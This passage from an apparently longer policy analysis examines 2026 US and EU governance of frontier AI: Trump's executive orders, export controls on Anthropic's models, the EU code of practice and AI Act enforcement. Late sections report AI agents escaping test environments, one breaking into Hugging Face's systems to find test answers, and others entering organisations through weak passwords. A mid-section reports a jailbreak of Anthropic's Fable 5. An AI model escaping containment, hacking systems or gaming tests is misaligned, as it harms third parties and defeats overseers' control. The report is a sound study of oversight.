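From spring 2026, White House officials decided what to do about frontier models, mostly with little help from CAISI. By autumn, they were reportedly taking direct charge of its staff. Between May and September, Trump cancelled an order on testing models, signed a milder one and declined to set up an industry regulator, while his administration forced two Anthropic models offline and then let them return. Many of the same people took part in each decision, so the sequence is a useful case for studying how personal ties, private access and weak agency capacity work together.

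### The order Trump didn't sign

Alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led to the first order. Officials spent weeks negotiating a text under which developers could let national security agencies examine their most advanced models before release. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on 21 May 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

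Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the AI executive order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Most other press details about that morning come from unnamed sources. In *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Pigman (2026) relays Politico's account that David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March, called the president without telling White House staff. Sacks reportedly warned that reviews would slow American companies, and he had told officials the night before that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the call surprised officials because Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it.

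His worry about mandatory review had some basis. A week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked him.

The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called to argue against signing. Musk called this false and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. This timing is compatible with the denials if Trump had already decided not to sign when he spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg.

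Sacks's call is fairly well supported. Several outlets reported it, and *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said Wiles herself blamed the call for the cancellation. But the outlets may have shared sources. Musk's and Zuckerberg's part in the cancellation is not established.

### What changed in twelve days

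Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, officials told WIRED (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump signed the order the next day. Gizmodo published the unsigned version in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and the Federal Register published the signed one as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

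| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government review | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| End of the review period | Release to "other trusted partners" | Same |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, set through classified tests | Same |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Same |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
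| Mandatory licensing | A clause states that the section doesn't authorise it | Same clause |
| Commerce's role | Consulted through the director of NIST | Same, but now names the commerce secretary too |

The May draft already contained most of the terms credited to Sacks. A source told Axios that he had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also reportedly pushed for the clause on licensing. Only the 30-day window was missing from the May draft, so Sacks didn't gain the other terms by stopping the first order. He may have won them earlier, or defended them in June against officials who wanted compulsory reviews.

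Even the cut from 90 days to 30 matters less than it seems, because the period ends when trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model. If Larch gave its partners two months with a model before selling it to the public, officials would get three months' warning before the public release.

Staffing also limits what testers could do with a longer window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would mean examining six models at once, and a 30-day review two. A team of thirty testers could put five people on each model for almost 13 weeks or fifteen people on each for just over four, which is about 64 person-weeks per model either way. The longer window would mainly have added calendar time. Testers need that time when their first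 tests turn out to be too easy, and software owners need it to repair the flaws that a model finds.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new software-flaw clearinghouse the department was supposed to lead.

### Applying the test for capture

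A test for capture starts with a benchmark that is open to dispute. A reasonable one here is that government testers should see a model with dangerous hacking abilities early enough for defenders to prepare. Kahn reports that 79% of Republican voters in one poll wanted the government to test models before release. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and it doesn't show how long testing should take. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the review but accept that 90 days is a real drawback in a fast-moving race. It is therefore debatable whether 30 days falls short of the benchmark, but having no order at all clearly did.

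Policy shifted both times. The cancellation left no review scheme for twelve days, and the signed order cut the maximum review by two-thirds.

All the evidence that companies also tried to shape the policy comes from unnamed sources. The Information reported that technology companies had pushed for a window of just 14 days. Semafor reported that industry figures succeeded by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Sacks has many AI investments, and some officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking rules, but no one has shown that he was acting for a company.

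The cause is hard to establish, but Sacks's call probably stopped the first order, since it came only hours before the ceremony. One of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". This helps explain why a single call could work, but not why Trump signed nearly the same text twelve days later.

Competition with China is the only explanation Trump gave publicly. It was reportedly also Sacks's main argument, so concern about China and Sacks's influence aren't rival explanations. Trump may have sincerely believed the argument and still have acted on it that morning because Sacks called. Concern about China could also be a reason to sign. Bessent wanted to discuss a similar framework with Beijing, and according to WIRED, those talks had to wait until Washington settled its own policy.

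The industry was divided, which further complicates the charge. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the May order, so any companies that welcomed its cancellation prevailed over two of the leading developers. Thin staffing would be a good reason for a shorter review, but none of the reports describes anyone making that argument to Trump.

The May cancellation is therefore good evidence of private influence, but it is grounds for suspecting capture only if Sacks was advancing the industry's interests. In June, the only grounds for suspicion are the 30-day figure. WIRED's sources say that Trump signed because he felt 30 days had enough industry support, which suggests that companies' consent had become a condition for signing. If this was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public still gained a review.

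### Anthropic's models go offline

The new framework was not due until 1 August, so the government had no settled procedure when the next problem arrived. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way round some of the safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials that he had scheduled to discuss something else. The officials reportedly encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day.

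The following evening Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks denied that the controls were linked to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon and publicly defended them as a reluctant last resort after the company's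 chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act.

Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that the Amazon researchers also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, but that every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but government testers could have checked it quickly, and the comparison should have come before the letter.

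It isn't clear that anyone in government evaluated the risks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members of Congress pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists seven officials who took part in the discussions, including Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and Kessler, but none from CAISI. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

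A larger testing body might have had an answer ready on Thursday night, but CAISI's lack of authority probably mattered more than its lack of staff. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the controls. He said this kind of letter doesn't need such a review. It imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking.

Jassy's call is a striking example of private access but a poor example of capture, because Amazon had little to gain from a ban on a product in which it had such a large stake. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about all frontier models, including those of other companies. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency had already been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected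 of ties to China. The company denied there was any basis for the suspicion. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also describes fears that China could obtain or copy Mythos. Competition with China had been the reason to leave developers alone in May but was a reason to shut off a developer's models in June, so it can't by itself explain which course the White House chose.

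Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible explanation. The administration had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel it. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. No document shows that this hostility caused the decision, but it could easily have made officials more willing to accept the worst interpretation of a disputed finding.

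### How the models came back

Officials at first told WIRED they would allow the models to return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to find a way to reopen access. The department let about 100 American companies and public bodies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

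As part of the settlement, which fell far short of a guarantee, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to lend staff to work beside government testers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another shutdown.

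One of the promises was Anthropic's offer of a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. This would ease CAISI's shortage of money and let it do more testing. It would also deepen CAISI's dependence on industry, because the agency might then be testing Anthropic's models on computers that Anthropic could withdraw.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant. The clause against mandatory licensing covers only one section of the June order, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the order. Sacks had opposed the May draft because he feared voluntary review would become a licence requirement, but three weeks later he was defending a licence requirement based on export law.

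That legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, since export rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But customers who use Fable over the internet never receive the model itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to such remote use of American technology, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it.

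### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day that Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of companies and organisations vetted by the White House. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned a normal release but restricted it at the administration's request. Kratsios's science office and Cairncross's cyber office took part. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this wasn't the company's preferred way to release a model and that he wanted a more sustainable arrangement for future launches. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to this decision too, and reports that the government later approved the models.

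The request to OpenAI weakens the idea that the administration acted only out of dislike for Anthropic, because the administration was on much better terms with OpenAI. It still treated the companies differently, sending OpenAI a polite request and Anthropic a legal order, but Anthropic had refused to withdraw its models voluntarily, while OpenAI agreed to the request. OpenAI had also just seen that refusing could lead to a legal order.

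There is no public record of the standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet. Five Democratic senators asked for one in August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They also wanted to know what legal authority officials rely on when they ask a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, was about to join OpenAI when he said that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". OpenAI had an interest in clearer rules, but the senators, who had no such interest, made much the same complaint.

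These two decisions would be hard to explain if industry had captured the White House, since both held back leading developers' newest products. They fit better with an administration in which the advisers who were most alarmed, or who had phoned most recently, could prevail.

### The Hassabis plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in the summer of 2026. He wanted the industry to pay for a body that would set AI standards and prevent harm. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times is the main account of what became of the idea, and it relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

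According to that report, many industry executives supported the concept. They argued for having one body set standards, which would have appealed to companies that had just watched officials improvise. After the Fable episode, Anthropic had asked for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, though the report doesn't say whether the company backed this plan. An industry-funded body could also offer salaries that CAISI can't.

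Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, each told Trump separately that they opposed the proposed regulator. They asked who would choose its members and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is a fear of capture in Stigler's sense, and it deserves to be taken seriously because an executive at one of those three firms is promoting the regulator. A standard based on how the three companies already test their models could add little to their costs while being expensive for everyone else to meet.

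The objectors also had interests at stake. Meta and Musk's xAI compete with the three companies, and Nvidia sells chips to developers who would buy fewer if they slowed down. Worry about who sits on a board is a reason to reserve seats for smaller companies or let the government appoint the members. It does not by itself justify keeping the existing light-touch approach, which the three men reportedly told Trump they preferred.

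Trump didn't agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff. Divisions within the industry explain this decision more than any other in 2026. Officials told executives that it was hard to build consensus while companies disagreed and chief executives contacted the president directly. Supporters of a new body therefore had to persuade the White House staff and then keep the president persuaded, while opponents only had to be the last to reach him. White House aides were also still learning about AI and asking people in the industry how it works, so they were poorly placed to tell Trump that Zuckerberg or Huang was wrong.

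The president's own views and the China argument may also have shaped the policy. In mid-September Trump said that the only AI regulation America needed was a "strong and smart president". A few hours later he called in to a live event held by Sacks's podcast, where Huang took the call on stage and praised his remarks.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Later that month Trump and the leaders of six companies instead signed the White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it although their leaders had opposed Hassabis's plan. Unlike that plan, the accord lets every company use its own auditor, so none has to worry that a rival will control the standard. It also means that no single institution can compare the results.

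The accord's outside auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times. The companies also promised to work to keep their models from gaining access to systems in unintended ways. These assessments are useful after a summer in which companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. But auditors would be judging each system against its designer's intentions, so if Larch deliberately built a model that helps customers probe hospital networks, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended.

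The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in early October reports to him and to Wiles, who had often favoured more scrutiny of AI companies. But its stated task is to keep America in the lead, and its remit includes dealing with consumers, religious groups and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers. Trump's announcement did not mention checking whether companies comply with the accord.

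No audit or board review under the accord appears to have become public by early December 2026, and no official seems to be responsible for collecting them. The companies may be doing the work privately. If Larch had signed and then skipped its audit, the public would probably find out only if an employee or the auditor disclosed it.

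## Lobbying and enforcement under the EU AI Act

The White House accord relies on companies to keep their promises, whereas the European Union's AI Act is a binding law that lets officials demand documents from developers, restrict their models and fine them. Companies lobbied with varying success as legislators drafted the Act, as experts wrote its detailed rules, and as officials prepared to enforce it.

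### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal mainly targeted risky uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, the European Parliament added rules requiring the developers of all "foundation models", roughly the same as general-purpose models, to assess and reduce the models' risks.

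France, Germany and Italy objected, and in November 2023 they circulated a joint paper proposing that developers regulate themselves through compulsory codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

Mistral also had Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, as an adviser and shareholder. O warned publicly that the Act could kill the company. He had former colleagues in power and sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. These ties are stronger than in most revolving-door cases, but they don't show that he changed France's position. President Macron already wanted a French rival to the American developers, and O's influence in France doesn't easily explain why Germany and Italy agreed.

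The negotiators settled in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The three governments didn't get self-regulation, but Parliament lost much of what it wanted.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess and reduce risks | Developers of all foundation models | Developers, under their own codes | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
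| Penalties | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Other developers still have to document their models and respect copyright, though the duties are lighter for many open models. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory describes most of the binding obligations as "severely watered down". That is fair compared with Parliament's text, but the final law is much stricter on general-purpose models than the Commission's original proposal.

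One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption and raise the computing threshold. Both changes would have suited a company like Mistral, which released open models and trained them with less computing power than the leading American companies did. This supports the conclusion in Wang's thesis that European firms mattered more than American ones. When Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral in February 2024, some members of Parliament suspected that the start-up had been lobbying for American interests. The investment is weak evidence of that, because it came after the lobbying and the two companies' interests had already overlapped.

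Figures on lobbying in Brussels would leave out much of industry's contact with national governments. A start-up whose adviser can call a minister does not need a large budget or a meeting in Brussels to lobby. SOMO's figure of more than €35 million in lobbying spending by five American technology companies in 2025 covers all EU technology rules, not only the AI Act. Industry accounted for 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023, but that share excludes meetings in Paris and Berlin.

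### Who wrote the code of practice

The final law left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. The legal duties behind the code bind developers whether or not they sign it. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the law, while one that refuses has to show this some other way.

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. They found that model developers got their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

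About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, small businesses and universities, had less access. Before meetings, they submitted questions through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't speak or write comments during these meetings. Sources told the campaigners that nobody circulated the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to do so. Civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were possible.

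Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had more chances to speak to the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society. Developers also know things about their models that the drafters needed to learn, which justifies holding workshops with them but not withholding the minutes from everyone else.

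The Commission hired three outside organisations to help run the process. The lead contractor, Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to promote the use of its AI assistant in French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. Accenture, a partner of several American developers, had bought the second, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Euronews reported in June 2025 that the campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman.

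Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions. With hundreds of organisations commenting, a busy drafter may read only the summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought it was important to know whether the contractors had declared them. There is no evidence that any contractor distorted a summary.

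### How the drafts changed

The second and third drafts give more direct evidence, because the campaigners could compare them with what companies had requested.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must check for | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets bought from others | Check that they respect copyright | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
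| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination. They had also objected that the copyright measures would make them prove their own compliance.

The rules shifted in the direction that companies had worked for, but the cause is less certain. The drafters may have been persuaded by the argument that the Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, which a biased hiring tool doesn't need. They were also working under political instructions. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would add no "extra burden". The US government also sent a letter that called the code excessively burdensome and urged the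 EU to pause the Act's implementation.

The changes to the third draft are a suspected case of capture, and the suspicion is better supported than it is for most AI rules. But the campaigners published their study in April 2025, so it does not cover the final version. In an opinion piece that June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the last stage. According to Dawn, EU officials rejected claims that industry had weakened the code.

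The final code appeared two months late, on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), it contains five copyright measures, one of which commits companies to respect website owners' refusals to let AI developers collect their content. It also recommends leaving known piracy sites out of training data.

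Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's AI code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies had leverage throughout because they could refuse, and a code without signatures would have been an embarrassment. One civil society representative predicted that the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign." Meta's refusal suggests that the drafters did not concede everything.

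### Unfinished standards and the digital omnibus

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses depend on technical standards. For instance, the law requires a bank's loan-scoring system to be accurate, and a standard turns that requirement into tests that the bank's supplier can run. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee whose members come from national standards organisations. Many of these members work for companies, including large American ones, or for consultancies. Taking part means years of meetings that the standards bodies don't pay for, and a large company can afford this more easily than a patients' group can.

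By 2025 the standards were late. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that standards and guidelines were progressing slowly and that many member states were having trouble setting up national enforcement authorities. These authorities, not the AI Office, oversee most high-risk systems, and governments should have named them by August 2025. The Commission was also behind. Its proposal to change the law, available from the Council of the EU, listed guidelines still in preparation on which systems count as high-risk and how to report serious incidents.

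In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the AI Act. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, technology businesses and their customers also pressed for later enforcement, but the Commission said it would not delay enforcement for the time being.

Four months later it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. It made several changes:

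- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products moved to August 2028.
- New bans cover AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives their starting date as 2 December 2026.
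- The AI Office gained responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and for systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

The omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026 as originally planned. This complicates any explanation of the delay based on lobbying by frontier developers or Washington, since both had attacked those rules. The delay mostly helped banks, employers, manufacturers and their software suppliers, many of them European. Large American companies also gained, since they sell software for hiring and lending.

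The unfinished standards are a good reason for some delay. If Larch sold a hiring tool in August 2026, it would have had to meet a legal accuracy requirement without knowing which tests would satisfy a regulator. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites the wish to have standards ready first as one reason for the delay. But late standards don't require a delay of sixteen months, or explain why the Commission didn't apply the simpler duties on time. In the meantime, anyone rejected by a faulty tool has to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

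Worries about competitiveness explain more of the political will. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted Europe to be a leading AI continent. The Commission then abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Birhane and colleagues note that von der Leyen explicitly advocated deregulation in October 2025, the month before the omnibus. Companies had spent years making the competitiveness argument, so it isn't independent of lobbying. However, European leaders had their own reasons to worry, because the EU was a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. The delay looks like a political choice that industry wanted and that missing standards made easy to defend.

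### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had stronger powers than either CAISI or UK AISI. Under Article 91 of the Act it can require a developer to hand over documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

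The office used these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied.

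The AI Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost about €19 million a year, roughly half of what the five companies SOMO examined spend on lobbying the EU. Only some of these employees enforce the rules on models. In July 2026 the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

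If those 38 people did all the monitoring and each investigation of a frontier developer occupied eight of them for a year, two investigations at once would leave 22 to follow every other developer, read the answers from more than 30 companies and handle incident reports. A third would leave 14. Each company, by contrast, could hire as many lawyers as its case needed.

Skills also matter more than headcount. The AI Office has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but it has to spread its staff across law, policy and technical work. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks and called for more technical experts. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who has criticised the industry's influence, agreed. Benifei supports the law, so he would be expected to want a larger office. The office can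 draw on a Scientific Panel of independent experts, but part-time advisers can't replace staff who know a particular model.

Access to models is another weakness. Earlier in 2026 the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill, and OpenAI offered access to a new model while EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said then that the new powers would secure access from August. But the EU waited months to test Mythos after the US government imposed export controls, and an unnamed EU official conceded that this could happen again. Article 92 binds Anthropic but not the US Commerce Department, so a developer willing to share a model with Brussels could still lack US permission.

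### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first large test of these powers concerns models that broke into other organisations' computers during safety testing. The best-documented attack began on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used an unknown flaw to get from its closed test environment to the open internet. It then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved.

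After that attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet, so they didn't have to break out. They got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November, the Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press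 and that the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The dependence on company information that weakens voluntary testing thus persists under a binding law. Officials can penalize a company for not reporting an incident, but only if they find out about the failure to report.

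The Commission received the latest answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the answers. It has not found that either company broke the law.

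### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If Larch's unreleased model escaped from a test and broke into a hospital in Lyon, Larch would argue that the whole event was testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes this view of the real cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product that someone had put into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters also thinks that the exemption probably keeps the Hugging Face attack outside the Act's reporting rules. If he is right, the Act may not have required the report on RubyGems, although the Commission says it did.

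The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage risks from the start of the main training run until a model's retirement. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase" unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. The two statements are compatible if the duty always applies but officials choose to enforce it during testing only when something goes wrong. A company could still object that the exemption has no such condition.

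The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's live systems certainly met that description, but the wording fits a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an accident.

The Commission has a stronger case under Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the companies failed to assess risks adequately during internal research. The duty to address development risks would mean little if every risk that appeared during development were exempt. The exemption also applies only before a model reaches the market, so it would protect OpenAI less for any model it had already released. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol.

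The Commission may have a stronger case against OpenAI than against Anthropic, even though Anthropic's partner made the more elementary mistake. The OpenAI incident affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, but it isn't publicly known whether any of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases is European.

Benifei and three other members of Parliament argue that the current rules don't cover the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected. Pandit suggests checking instead whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promises they made by signing the code of practice, including the promise to reassess risks after a serious incident. That would give the code a use its many critics didn't expect. He considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved on to another.

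### Enforcement and the case for capture

Proceedings are planned against OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most powerful AI companies, even though both had signed the code. This counts against the claim that industry has captured the AI Office. A captured agency could easily have excused inaction by accepting the voluntary documents or agreeing with the lawyers who think the Act doesn't apply. Instead, the Commission asked twice for more and adopted a reading of the law that both companies have reason to oppose.

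The proceedings are much weaker evidence against claims about the earlier stages, because officials can vigorously enforce a rule that has already been weakened. An investigation of computer break-ins does nothing for an author whose copyright protections shrank between two drafts, or for a job applicant who has to wait until December 2027. The incidents were also unusually public and embarrassing, so they are weak evidence of how the office treats a breach that only the developer knows about.

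No one has yet paid a fine under these rules. The Commission will have to decide how strictly to enforce them while President Trump accuses it of "robbing" American companies, as he did after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If it closes the cases or accepts promises instead of imposing fines, regulatory capture will be only one possible explanation. The Commission might also fear American tariffs, expect to lose in court over the research exemption, or lack the engineers to prove what went wrong inside a company's test environment.

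## Oversight in Britain and South Korea

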